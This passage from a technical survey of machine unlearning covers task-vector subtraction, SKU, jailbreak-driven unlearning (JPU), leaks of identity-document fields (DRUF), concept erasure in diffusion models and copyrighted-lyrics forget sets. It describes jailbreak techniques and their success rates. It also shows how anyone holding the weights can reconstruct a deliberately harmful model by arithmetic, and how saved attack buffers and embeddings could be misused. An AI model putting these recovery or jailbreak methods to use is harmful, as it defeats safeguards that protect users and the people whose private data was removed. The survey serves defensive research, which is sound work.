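Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, had already found a gentler kind of negation, which begins by making a model worse. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on the unwanted behaviour, meaning that they trained it further on examples of it. The difference between the copy's weights and the original's is a task vector, τ, and they subtracted a multiple of it from the original:

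τ = θ_ft − θ_o

θ_u = θ_o − ατ

Here θ_o is the original model, θ_ft is the fine-tuned copy, and θ_u is the edited model. The scale α sets how much to subtract, and Ilharco and colleagues chose it by testing values on held-out data.

In one test they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments. The original model produced toxic text in 4.8% of 1,000 samples, and the fine-tuned copy did so in 57%. Subtracting the task vector from the original model lowered its share to 0.8%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9 on Wikipedia articles. Gradient ascent eliminated the toxic texts but pushed perplexity above ten billion. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed almost nothing, so the improvement came from the direction of the task vector.

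The procedure is gentler because fine-tuning has a natural limit, since a bad reply can't become more than 100% likely. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, proved for a simple classifier that the task-vector method converges while gradient ascent does not. They also found that damage builds up when a developer unlearns several datasets in turn.

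Even a single subtraction can suppress more than intended, because the same weights serve many purposes. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls this weight entanglement and argues that plain fine-tuning does nothing to prevent it. Barez and colleagues describe subtraction as easy to implement but sensitive to its settings.

### Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning

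Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, put more work into the harmful copy. Their method, Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU), first trains a model θ_bad with three losses:

- Guided distortion is ordinary training on harmful prompts and their harmful replies.
- Random disassociation pairs each harmful prompt with harmful replies to other prompts, which widens the range of harmful text that the model learns.
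- Preservation divergence compares θ_bad with the original model on normal prompts.

The paper is unclear about the last of these. According to its text, the loss drives θ_bad away from the original on normal prompts, so that the subtraction will reverse the change. With the signs as printed in its equations, the loss would instead keep the two models close. In the second stage, Liu and colleagues subtract the whole change, so α is 1:

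θ_u = θ_o − (θ_bad − θ_o)

They used the same two datasets as Yao and colleagues, with 100 test prompts of each kind, and GPT-4 judged whether replies were harmful. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. Perplexity here measures how unnatural the replies to normal prompts are, as scored by another language model.

| Method | Harmful replies, forget-set prompts | Harmful replies, new prompts | Perplexity, normal prompts |
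|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57% | 55% | 19.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 2% | 1% | over 1,000 |
| Plain task vector | 35% | 39% | 72.2 |
| SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.9 |

With 100 prompts, the gap between 2% and 3% is a single reply, so SKU was about as safe as gradient ascent and far more fluent. But fluent answers can still be wrong, and SKU's answers to normal prompts matched the original model's much less closely than before. The similarity score fell from 0.85 to −1.21, a smaller drop than with gradient ascent, which scored −2.12.

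Most of SKU's advantage over a plain task vector comes from the mismatched replies. Without them, the rate of harmful replies to forget-set prompts rose from 3% to 28.5%. SKU therefore needs a broadly harmful θ_bad to repair the model thoroughly, and a developer who trains a narrower one to limit the risk will probably remove less harmful behavior.

Liu and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Exclusive Unlearning*. They applied an adapted version of SKU to four newer models, using 40,000 harmful examples and aiming to keep either medical or mathematical ability. Across both settings, jailbreaks succeeded against the SKU models in 3.6% to 11.9% of attempts, compared with 10% to 53% for the original models. Gradient ascent with a retain term was far less consistent, with rates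 from 0% to 42%.

SKU had mixed effects on the abilities to be kept. Sasaki and colleagues replaced the preservation loss with training on the medical or mathematical data, so subtracting the resulting model might also remove some of the skill. Scores for summarising patients' questions fell on three of the four models, but scores on school mathematics problems rose on all four.

Their own method held jailbreaks to 0.3% or less without any harmful examples, by making the model forget nearly everything outside the chosen field. That is a serious drawback for a general assistant. One model that kept its medical ability went from solving 71% of the school mathematics problems to 0.4%.

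### Recovering the harmful model

Subtraction creates another sensitive object besides the forget set, the harmful model θ_bad. A thief could use θ_bad to produce harmful replies to new questions, while the forget set contains only a fixed list of prompts and replies. Deleting θ_bad after the subtraction may not get rid of it. An invented model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows why. Its score is w₁ − w₂ for a harmful reply and w₁ + w₂ for a normal reply, and a score s gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

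| Model | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Probability of harmful reply | Probability of normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, θ_o | (1.5, 1.0) | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Harmful, θ_bad | (2.5, 0.0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Edited, θ_u | (0.5, 2.0) | 0.18 | 0.92 |

Harmful training changed the weights by (1, −1), and subtracting that change from the original weights gives (0.5, 2.0). The normal reply's probability stays the same because its score depends on w₁ + w₂, where the two changes cancel out. If the score had depended on w₁ alone, the probability would have fallen from 0.82 to 0.62, a small example of weight entanglement.

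Now suppose that the developer deletes θ_bad, keeps θ_o as a backup and publishes θ_u. Rearranging SKU's formula gives:

θ_bad = 2θ_o − θ_u

In the example, 2 × (1.5, 1.0) − (0.5, 2.0) = (2.5, 0.0), which is exactly the harmful model. The calculation needs no forget set and no training. The original model, θ_o, is also halfway between θ_bad and θ_u, so a developer who deletes θ_o but keeps the other two can still reconstruct it.

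For its Llama models, SKU used LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The add-on that makes the model harmful and the one that repairs it are then the same except for their sign. If a developer distributes the repair as an add-on, anyone who has the original model can reverse the sign and produce the harmful model.

If the developer publishes the weights of both versions, anyone who downloaded them can do the calculation. If the model is hosted, only an insider or someone who stole the weights could do it. The tests in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) already assume an attacker with access to the weights from before unlearning. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar cancellation that works on a model's internal signals. The method averages the difference between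 the edited and earlier models' signals and subtracts it while the edited model runs, which can bring back forgotten answers.

Gradient ascent doesn't train a harmful model, but the same formula can still produce one. After a single step, θ_u = θ_o + η∇ℓ, so 2θ_o − θ_u = θ_o − η∇ℓ, which is the original model after one ordinary training step on the harmful text. Over hundreds of steps, the result no longer matches ordinary training because the gradient changes along the way.

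### When the recovery fails

The simple formula assumes that α is 1, as it was in both SKU papers. For any other scale, the harmful model is θ_o + (θ_o − θ_u)/α, and an outsider may not know α. If the developer of the two-weight model had used α = 0.5, the edited weights would be (1.0, 1.5). An outsider who assumed α = 1 would get (2.0, 0.5), which gives the harmful reply a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.92. A wrong guess produces a milder or more extreme version of the harmful model, and the outsider can test several values. Keeping α secret therefore offers little protection, unless the developer used different scales for different parts of the model.

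Rounding the weights can do more to hide the harmful model. Developers often publish weights with few digits to save memory. If the outsider has an exact copy of the original, a rounding error in θ_u carries over to the recovered model at the same size when α is 1, and at ten times the size when α is 0.1. Rounding that is coarse enough to hide most of the changes will often undo the unlearning too, because many weights round to the same value before and after unlearning. But in one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), rounding to four bits per weight did not bring back what gradient ascent had removed from a model with six billion weights. Rounding may therefore sometimes blur the harmful model without undoing the unlearning.

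If the developer trains the edited model further and the weights move by δ, the formula returns θ_bad − δ instead of θ_bad. A small δ would probably leave the recovered model harmful, but a large one could ruin it.

The direction of δ also matters. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied very small networks whose encoded concepts can be read directly from the weights. After erasing a concept with a task vector, they trained the networks only on other concepts, and in 83% of cases the erased concept came back. The weights had moved almost exactly along the line of the original erasure. If the same happens in large language models, which Kodama and colleagues leave to future work, later training would shorten the distance between the two snapshots but leave its direction visible, so an outsider would again have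 to guess a scale.

### What an attacker gains

For the models in these experiments, recovering θ_bad would help an attacker very little. Anyone able to calculate it already has the original model, and the original Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to more than half of the harmful prompts. The calculation would only save the attacker a short training run, because the harmful examples are public and SKU needs at most 1,000 training steps with one or two examples each. Even harmless training can weaken a model's safeguards. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on medical instructions alone, the success rate of jailbreaks on one test set rose from 18% to 60%.

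The recovered model is more valuable to an outsider when the forget set is secret. Suppose a developer has mined a list of private phone numbers, including Ellison's, and uses SKU to remove them. An outsider could train the original model on any amount of public harmful text without making her number more likely. But the developer has already trained θ_bad on the list, so it might print her number almost every time instead of about half the time, and it might readily print other numbers that the original gave only once in a thousand attempts.

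SKU's mismatched replies could make this worse. If the collected material contained phone numbers, these replies would train θ_bad to answer a question about one person with another person's number. An outsider could then collect numbers without knowing the prompts red-teaming had found, although many would be attributed to the wrong person.

If the forget set is secret, the developer should therefore guard the original model as closely as θ_bad once the edited version is public. If the original is already public, deleting θ_bad achieves little, and it is safer not to use private material in this kind of subtraction.

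*Unmerge* (2026) avoids training a separate harmful model by estimating the vector to subtract from the internal signals that the forget set produces, so there is one fewer file to steal. Someone who has the weights from before and after unlearning can still recover the estimated vector by subtracting one set from the other, though adding it to the original model may not make that model as harmful as one trained for the purpose.

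## Searching again after each round of unlearning: jailbreak prompts, private document fields and erased images

Gradient ascent and the subtraction of a harmful model both use a forget set that the developer fixes in advance. After the first updates, that set may no longer match the model's faults. Its prompts no longer elicit the unwanted output, but other prompts still do, and the update may bring out material that the model rarely produced before. Some newer methods therefore search again after each round of unlearning and rebuild the forget set from the current model's behavior. Each search also adds to the record of unwanted material.

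### Why a fixed forget set goes stale

An invented model with two weights shows how this happens. The model gives a harmful reply with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the values x₁ and x₂ describe the prompt. A plain harmful question has the values (1, 0), and the same question disguised as fiction has (0.3, 1). When both weights are 2, the model gives a harmful reply to the plain question 88% of the time and to the disguised one 93% of the time.

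Suppose the forget set contains only the plain question. The question's score doesn't depend on w₂, so unlearning changes only w₁. When w₁ has dropped to −3, the model gives a harmful reply to the plain question 5% of the time, but still gives one to the disguised question 75% of the time. Training on the disguised question would lower w₂ as well, but the developer has to find it first.

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, saw a similar pattern in a real language model after unlearning with Eraser, an older method based on gradient ascent. They identified the neurons that mattered most when the model answered plain harmful questions and those that mattered most when a jailbreak succeeded. The two groups hardly overlapped in the middle layers, but towards the last layers the signals from the jailbreaks converged with those from the plain questions. The jailbreaks had reached the same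 output through parts of the model that unlearning had not changed.

Searches that adapt to the model also recover material that fixed tests miss. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had unlearned facts about invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. A second language model rewrote each test question, received a score for how much of the answer each version drew out, and revised the highest-scoring versions, trying up to 4,220 per question. For a model that had learned to answer "I don't know", the share of facts recovered rose from zero with the original questions to 22% with the rewritten ones. For a model unlearned with SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimisation, it rose from 2% to 60%.

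The rewriting model had access to the correct answers, so some of these recoveries may be due to prompts that hinted at those answers. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) uses the same kind of search because standard tests, with their straightforward questions, can't show whether a more carefully built prompt would still recover the information.

### Jailbreak Path Unlearning

Wang and colleagues' own method, Jailbreak Path Unlearning (JPU), makes the search part of the training. Its objective has an attacker and a defender:

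min_θ max_π E_{x∼π}[L_p(Φ(x))] + λ · L_u(D_r)

Here π is the attacker's strategy for writing prompts, x is one of those prompts, and Φ(x) is the jailbreak path, the route that the prompt's signals take through the model. The loss L_p is large when that route leads to harmful output, and L_u is the loss on the retain set D_r. The inner part of the formula finds the strategy that maximizes L_p, and the outer part changes the weights θ to reduce it. An exact solution would require trying every possible attack, so JPU approximates the attacker with a stored collection of prompts, the attack buffer.

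Wang and colleagues filled the buffer with about 200 templates and strategies from published attacks. Some put a harmful question inside computer code or an elaborate scenario, and others add a string of characters that makes the model more likely to agree. Each entry contains the template, the harmful question, the complete prompt and a history of changes to it. The questions come from a public set of 50.

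In each round, JPU draws prompts from the buffer and calculates the current model's refusal loss on each one. This loss is the negative log probability of a standard refusal, such as "I cannot assist". JPU keeps prompts with a loss above 0.5 and discards the others because the model already refuses them. If the loss is an average over tokens, as such losses usually are, 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 per token. JPU then alters the questions in the remaining prompts to make new ones, trains on both, and adds the new prompts that work to the buffer.

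This rule takes little compute because it doesn't require generating an answer or judging one. But the refusal loss is also high when the model refuses in different words or answers harmlessly, so the buffer will keep some prompts that don't elicit harmful answers.

JPU next selects which weights to change. Successful jailbreaks often make a model begin its reply with "Sure", so JPU traces the raw score of that word back to the neurons that contributed most to it. It then subtracts what the same neurons contribute on ordinary prompts. The connections with the highest remaining scores form a mask, and the safety part of the update changes only those connections.

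The update itself minimises a loss with three parts:

L = L_h + β · L_s + λ · L_u

- L_h makes the standard refusal more likely after each prompt from the buffer.
- L_s pulls the model's internal signals towards the average of a reference set of safe ones.
- L_u is ordinary training on the retain set, and it can change all of the weights.

Wang and colleagues set β to 4 and λ to 1, so the internal signals count for more than the wording of the refusal.

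The tests of JPU used two models that already had safety training. The main test used a mixture of about 70,000 jailbreak prompts. The table also includes an attack that changes the settings for choosing tokens, and AutoDAN, which evolves fluent jailbreak prompts. CKU, another unlearning method, is the best rival in every row, tied with Eraser in the third.

| Model and attack | Original | Best rival | JPU |
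|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, mixed test | 21.15% | 8.15% | 4.44% |
| Llama 3 8B, mixed test | 16.43% | 14.10% | 12.20% |
| Llama 2 7B, changed settings | 19% | 7% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B, changed settings | 17% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B, AutoDAN, second question set | 24.46% | 9.83% | 11.15% |

On the mixed test, JPU cut the success rate by about four-fifths for Llama 2 but only by about a quarter for Llama 3. Roughly 3,100 of the 70,000 prompts still worked on Llama 2, and roughly 8,500 still worked on Llama 3. On the AutoDAN test in the last row, two other methods did better than JPU.

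The mixed test also resembles the training material. It uses the same 50 questions, and five of its six attack methods also produced material for the buffer, though with different templates. It therefore mostly measures resistance to new variants of familiar attacks. Results on the attack that changes the settings are better evidence of a broader effect, because the buffer contained nothing like it.

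To check whether the repeated search mattered, Wang and colleagues compared JPU with a version that kept its first buffer throughout. On Llama 2, JPU was safer whether the buffer held one, two or three types of attack. On a test with harmless questions, JPU also lowered the rate of wrong refusals, from 28.8% to 22.4% for Llama 2 and from 3.2% to 1.6% for Llama 3.

### Refusing and forgetting

JPU trains the model to refuse. In its simplest form, refusal training minimises −log p(r | q), where q is a question about the unwanted material and r is a refusal. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as unlearning. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) lists it as one of three mainstream approaches to unlearning, but Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for removal.

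JPU is unlearning only in the broader sense, because nobody has traced the model's harmful answers to particular training documents. Besides teaching the model a stock phrase, it changes the model's internal signals. But the tests attacked the model only through its prompts and settings. They did not try further training, which can bring back suppressed material.

For jailbreaks, suppression may be good enough. Ren and colleagues call it the more pragmatic option because true removal often means changing all of a model's weights, which takes a lot of computation and can damage other abilities.

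Deletion has weaknesses too, according to Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*. Methods that push down particular strings of tokens can miss the underlying knowledge or leave the model printing gibberish. Yang and colleagues combine deletion with refusal, using a measure called free energy:

E = −log Σ_v e^(z_v)

Here z_v is the model's raw score for token v, and the sum covers every possible token. With only two tokens, raw scores of 8 and 1 give an energy of about −8, and scores of 1 and 1 give about −1.7. Low energy suggests that the model has a confident answer. The method raises the energy for the forgotten material and then makes the model refuse whenever the energy exceeds a threshold. The operator can apply this threshold without keeping a list of forbidden items. However, *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) shows that refusals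 can reveal what a model has forgotten.

Refusal training also makes the stored record less harmful, because the JPU loop never has to save a harmful answer.

### The attack buffer as a sensitive record

The prompts in the buffer remain sensitive because the model may still contain the knowledge they are meant to extract. JPU discards the prompts that the model has learned to refuse and keeps the rest, so by the last round the buffer is close to a list of the finished model's remaining weaknesses. The history in each entry also shows how to make further variants.

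Some prompts in a stolen buffer would also work on other companies' models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it works strongly on the first model and if the two models represent prompts in similar ways. They also found that training another model on the target's replies to harmless prompts made attacks developed on that model transfer better to the target. Someone with a stolen buffer could use such a model to sort and improve the prompts before trying any on the target.

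The templates and questions in Wang and colleagues' experiment were already public, so stealing them would mostly save a thief the work of testing them. A theft would do much more harm to a company that fills its buffer with its own unpublished attacks.

### A forget set of names and document numbers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Evidence*, describe a loop that records the unwanted text itself, whereas a jailbreak buffer records ways of getting such text out of a model. They studied models that read pictures of identity documents and fill in fields such as name, birth date and document number. If the picture contains no readable document, the model should have nothing to fill in, but it may print the details of somebody whose document was in its training data.

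The team trained three such models, with 15 passes over 5,000 documents for each dataset, which probably encouraged memorisation. They showed the models pictures without readable text and counted a leak when two of three private fields matched the same person exactly. When trained on DocXPand-25k, a noisy public dataset, LLaVA-1.5 leaked in 83.5% of attempts and Idefics2 in 18.9%. On IDNet, which has cleaner pictures, LLaVA-1.5 leaked in 0.4%.

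Xu and colleagues argue that a developer can't list these leaks in advance, because they depend on the state of the model. Their method, the Dynamic Relational Unlearning Framework (DRUF), pauses every 500 training steps to look for them. It shows the current model 100 cropped photographs of faces, each with the same instruction, and compares the outputs with a library of the people in the training data. Each distinct pair of a given name and a document number that leaks goes into a new forget set, which replaces the old one for the next round.

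DRUF treats each pair as a unit, because a name is much more dangerous next to the matching document number. Its forget loss is:

L_forget = −K_a · K_b

K_a measures how far the updated model's probabilities for the name differ from the original model's, and K_b does the same for the number. Training lowers the loss by increasing the product of K_a and K_b. If K_a is 2 and K_b is 0.5, a small increase in K_b lowers the loss four times as much as an equal increase in K_a, so training concentrates on the field that has changed less. The product has no upper limit, a weakness it shares with gradient ascent, so a retain term keeps the model close to the original on ordinary documents. When the team removed the retain term, the model became much worse at reading ordinary documents.

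The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 with pictures that contain no document. The extraction score measures how well the model reads normal documents, where 1 is the best possible score. SCRUB is an earlier method that pushes a model away from its original behaviour on the forget set and keeps it close to that behaviour on the retain set.

| Method | Outputs with a leak | Distinct pairs leaked | Extraction score |
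|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.2% | 62 | 0.852 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0 | 0.119 |
| Training on wrong answers | 42.8% | 90 | 0.852 |
| SCRUB | 4.9% | 34 | 0.837 |
| DRUF | 0.1% | 5 | 0.808 |

The number of distinct pairs matters as much as the leak rate. The original model repeatedly printed the same few people's details. SCRUB cut the leak rate by more than 90%, but it cut the number of distinct pairs by less than half. Training on wrong answers lowered the leak rate but raised the number of distinct pairs exposed from 62 to 90. Suppressing the most frequent answers may have let through others that a forget set fixed at the start would not include.

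A separate comparison tested repeated searching directly and found a smaller benefit. The original model leaked in 22.6% of attempts with pictures. DRUF reduced this to 0.6% with a fixed forget set and to zero with a changing one, so most of the improvement came from the other parts of the method. When the team tried 500 fixed targets, the extraction score collapsed to 0.055. They blame the fixed set, but the large number of targets may have caused the collapse.

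Another experiment supports that explanation. When DRUF used 10 pictures to look for leaks, the final leak rate was 22.8%. With 100 pictures it was 0.1%, and the extraction score was 0.808. With 500, the leak rate stayed at 0.1%, but the extraction score fell to 0.306. The largest search gave the method more to unlearn and produced a worse model. Unlearning after the smaller searches also suppressed pairs that those searches had never found, so a developer doesn't need to put everyone in the forget set.

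To recognise a leak, however, DRUF needs the library of everyone in the training data. That library is far larger than any of the forget sets, and a developer who deletes the training documents must still keep it to run the check. The forget sets are easier to delete. Each update uses only the latest one, so the developer can delete the previous list as soon as a new search is complete. The experiments used public datasets, but a bank that used DRUF on its customers' passports would be compiling lists of real people.

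### Embeddings that bring back an erased image

In image models, the search can produce a record that nobody can read. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The software turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder combines the embeddings into a signal that guides the noise removal. Concept erasure means training such a model to stop drawing something, such as nudity or a particular painter's style.

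Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, alternated between searching for an embedding that made the current model draw the erased concept and updating the model against it. The embedding did not have to match a real word, which made the search easier. Attacks succeeded 73% of the time on a version of Stable Diffusion with nudity erased by an earlier method, and 21% of the time after the new training. The team got this result by changing the text encoder instead of the part that removes the noise, and by adding a retain set to protect the quality of other pictures.

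Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, made the search much faster. Their method uses four rounds of eight embeddings each and takes about four minutes. By their count, the 2024 method needs 800 embeddings and 1,170 minutes. The same attack succeeded against their model 12.7% of the time, but another attack, which learns a new embedding from example pictures, still succeeded 59.9% of the time.

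Yin and colleagues checked their search by generating a picture from each of the 32 saved embeddings. The pictures matched the concept well for nudity and Picasso's style, so those embeddings worked as prompts, but the match was poor for violence and illegal activity. The first two rounds had erased nearly all of Van Gogh's style, and later searches found little. An embedding fits the version of the model it came from and may stop working after the next update.

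A file of these embeddings contains only numbers, so a search for forbidden words would find nothing. To learn what the file contains, a reviewer has to generate pictures from it, which recreates the unwanted material. To use the file, a thief would need a compatible text encoder and software that accepts embeddings directly, so an ordinary website with a text box would not be enough. The thief might not need the erased model's weights to make embeddings for it. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) includes a test for embeddings learned elsewhere and then transferred to the erased model.

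If the original model is public, an attacker gains little from saved embeddings, because plain words already produce the concept in that model. The embeddings are more useful for attacking other erased versions of the same model.

### Who could use each record

| Loop | What the record holds | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| JPU | Harmful questions, working jailbreaks and ways to vary them | Anyone who can send prompts to the model, an earlier snapshot or a similar model |
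| DRUF | Given names with matching document numbers | Anyone who can open the file |
| Concept erasure | Embeddings that match no readable words | Someone with a compatible image model that accepts embeddings |

The document list is the most dangerous of the three, because a thief can use it without any model. Updating the model can make a stolen jailbreak or embedding useless, unless the thief also has an older snapshot. Further unlearning has no effect on a stolen document number, which stays usable until the document expires or the issuing office replaces it.

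## Songs and books: choosing the text that a model should stop reproducing

In the loops described so far, the forget set comes from the model's own failures. In a copyright complaint, by contrast, a music publisher names a song, and the developer has to work out which pieces of text to train against. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) call this step forget set curation in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*. Their benchmark for it, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, most of them from the free library Project Gutenberg. The aim is for the model to stop reciting the requested works while still answering questions about them and reciting other works as well as before.

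### When a passage counts as extractable

A passage is extractable if the model will continue it word for word with at least a stated probability. To test this, the developer gives the model the real text up to some point and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the true continuation, as in the calculation for Marta Ellison's phone number.

CleanSlate requires a probability of at least 0.001, or one exact copy in a thousand attempts. Its continuations are 100 characters long, or about 25 tokens of English, so a continuation passes if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.001^(1/25), or about 0.76. The geometric mean is the value that would give the same product if every token had it. A single unlikely token can lower it sharply. If 24 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and one has 0.001, their ordinary average is 0.91, but the passage fails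 because their product is only about 0.0003.

The calculation takes one pass through the model and no sampling, but the developer must already have the true continuation.

A model can reproduce a short continuation without having memorised it, simply because the text is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from the training data of the model OLMo 2 32B with similar passages written later, which the model could not have memorised. With continuations of ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of those from the training passages and 1.84% of those from the later ones. Predictability could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

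CleanSlate's continuations fall between those two lengths. Songs are a hard case because their lyrics repeat. Jha and colleagues found that two models gave high probabilities to parts of "Drive" by The Weeknd, a song released after both models were trained. In those parts, the continuation is nearly the same as the prompt, so the model only has to repeat the prompt.

The test can also miss nearly exact copies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found passages that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly but a more than 85% chance of reproducing almost exactly. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, point out that near copies can also infringe copyright. A model that changed one word in every line of a song could pass CleanSlate's retest without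 satisfying the song's owner.

A probability below 0.001 also doesn't mean that the text has gone from the weights. For Llama 3.1 70B and *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues used a newer book by the same author as the baseline. They found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could reliably extract only 12.3% of it word for word. An unlearning method could push the probability of the extractable passages below the threshold and still leave them as firmly encoded as the rest of the memorised text.

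### How much of a book a model can reproduce

The threshold of 0.001 comes from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), who tested 14 models on passages starting every ten characters in 200 books. Each continuation had 50 tokens, so the geometric mean of the token probabilities had to reach 0.87. Most models had memorised little of most books, and for random passages from Books3, a training collection of nearly 200,000 books, Llama 3.1 70B met the threshold only about 0.6% of the time. But the same model had memorised almost all of *1984*, and from the first few words of the first Harry Potter novel it generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

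Commercial chatbots have safeguards that those models lacked. In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), measuring how much of the same novel each reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. The figures were 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. The Claude and GPT models reproduced the text only after a jailbreak. Most experiments with other copyrighted books yielded 10% or less.

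Some higher estimates are doubtful. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that models reproduced up to 90% of some books after fine-tuning. Cooper (2026) rejects this figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* because it counts matches as short as five words. The usual minimum for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

### Why a song is scattered over the training text

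Deleting the official lyrics page would not remove a song from a training corpus, because other documents quote it. Jha and colleagues found lyrics from Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a Python file that stores them, a *Baltimore Sun* article about a flash mob, and an answer on a programming site that uses them as filler text. A restaurant critic had used the chorus in a paragraph about a sandwich, and a website had turned the lyrics into pick-up lines. In one corpus of about ten billion tokens, at least 147 documents contained parts of the song. Exact matches of five or more words covered 94.2% of the song, and matches of 25 or more words covered 56.4%.

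A song can also contain older text. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" quotes a poem from 1910, and about a fifth of the song's lyrics matched a corpus collected before its release. A developer who removed every match would also remove parts of the poem.

The widely copied parts of a song or book tend to be the ones a model can recite. Choruses pass the threshold more often than verses, and the passages that pass differ from model to model. This correlation doesn't show which documents the model learned the words from.

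### Searching the corpus or using the lyrics

For each of six models, the team selected 50 works for an unlearning request from those the model could partly reproduce. A work qualified if at least 5% of its text windows were extractable. One model had only 38 such works. The team then built forget sets in two ways.

The team used two tools to search the corpora for related text. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks pieces of text by the words they share with the lyrics, giving rare words more weight. Infini-gram mini finds the longest exact matches. The team cut the results into windows of 200 characters, using the first half as the prompt and the second half as the text to suppress, and kept at most 128 windows per work. Some windows will have contained more of other text, such as a restaurant review, than of the song.

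The other forget set contained the lyrics or book text itself, cut into the same windows that the retest used. Jha and colleagues meant this as a stress test, since a developer would not normally train on the test data.

The table shows how much the number of extractable windows fell on average after unlearning with SimNPO, the simplified form of negative preference optimisation. The last column averages six tests of general ability.

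| Source of the forget set | Fall in requested works | Fall in all other works | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, early training text | 21.4% | 23.4% | −0.5 points |
| BM25, later training text | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.0 points |
| Exact matches, later training text | 21.6% | 26.2% | −0.4 points |
| The test passages | 99.4% | 86.3% | −5.5 points |

With search, the number of extractable windows fell by about 21% for the requested works and by slightly more for other works. Llama 3.1 8B had the worst result, with a drop of at most 29% for the requested works and more than half for the others. Only OLMo 3 32B consistently had a larger drop for the requested works.

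The search corpora belong to the OLMo 3 models, so they were only a substitute for the other four models' real training text. But OLMo 3 7B also hardly changed, even though the team had searched text from its own training mix, so the substitution doesn't explain the weak results. The size of the forget sets doesn't fully explain them either. For OLMo 3 32B, the test passages made up a set ten times as large as any search produced. For Llama, that set was only a third larger than the largest search set, yet the reduction in requested works rose from 17% to 100%.

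The test passages caused heavy collateral suppression. Jha and colleagues suspect that the works share supporting text in the corpus. The retain set probably contributed too, because it consisted of 1,646 Wikipedia passages and the model was therefore not trained to keep any lyrics. The model could easily satisfy both halves of the objective by suppressing song lyrics in general. The results by type of work fit this explanation. Unrequested songs lost 99.5% of their extractable windows and unrequested books lost 66.9%, although a typical request included only one or two books.

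How much this matters depends on what the developer wants. A company that wants its chatbot to recite no lyrics might welcome the 86.3%, but the lost abilities are harder to accept. Llama's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 64.6 to 27.0. Qwen3 8B's score on questions about the songs and books themselves, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, fell from 34.7 to 12.8.

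### The same forget set with three unlearning methods

The team also tested two other methods on the same forget sets. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a copy of itself in which each token of the unwanted text has a much lower raw score. RMU scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes the unwanted text. These averages cover three of the six models, so the SimNPO figures differ from those above.

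| Method | Forget set | Fall in requested works | Fall in all other works | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | BM25, early training text | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 points |
| UNDIAL | BM25, early training text | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 points |
| RMU | BM25, early training text | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 points |
| SimNPO | The test passages | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 points |
| UNDIAL | The test passages | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 points |
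| RMU | The test passages | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 points |

A forget set that looked almost useless with SimNPO worked nearly as well with UNDIAL as the lyrics themselves did. Part of the difference may come from the settings. The SimNPO run made one pass over the forget set and weighted the forget term at an eighth of the retain term, while the UNDIAL run made two passes and weighted the terms equally.

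The loss functions also differ in a way that matters for search results. With the settings used here, the SimNPO loss for one window is:

L = −log σ(2ℓ), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

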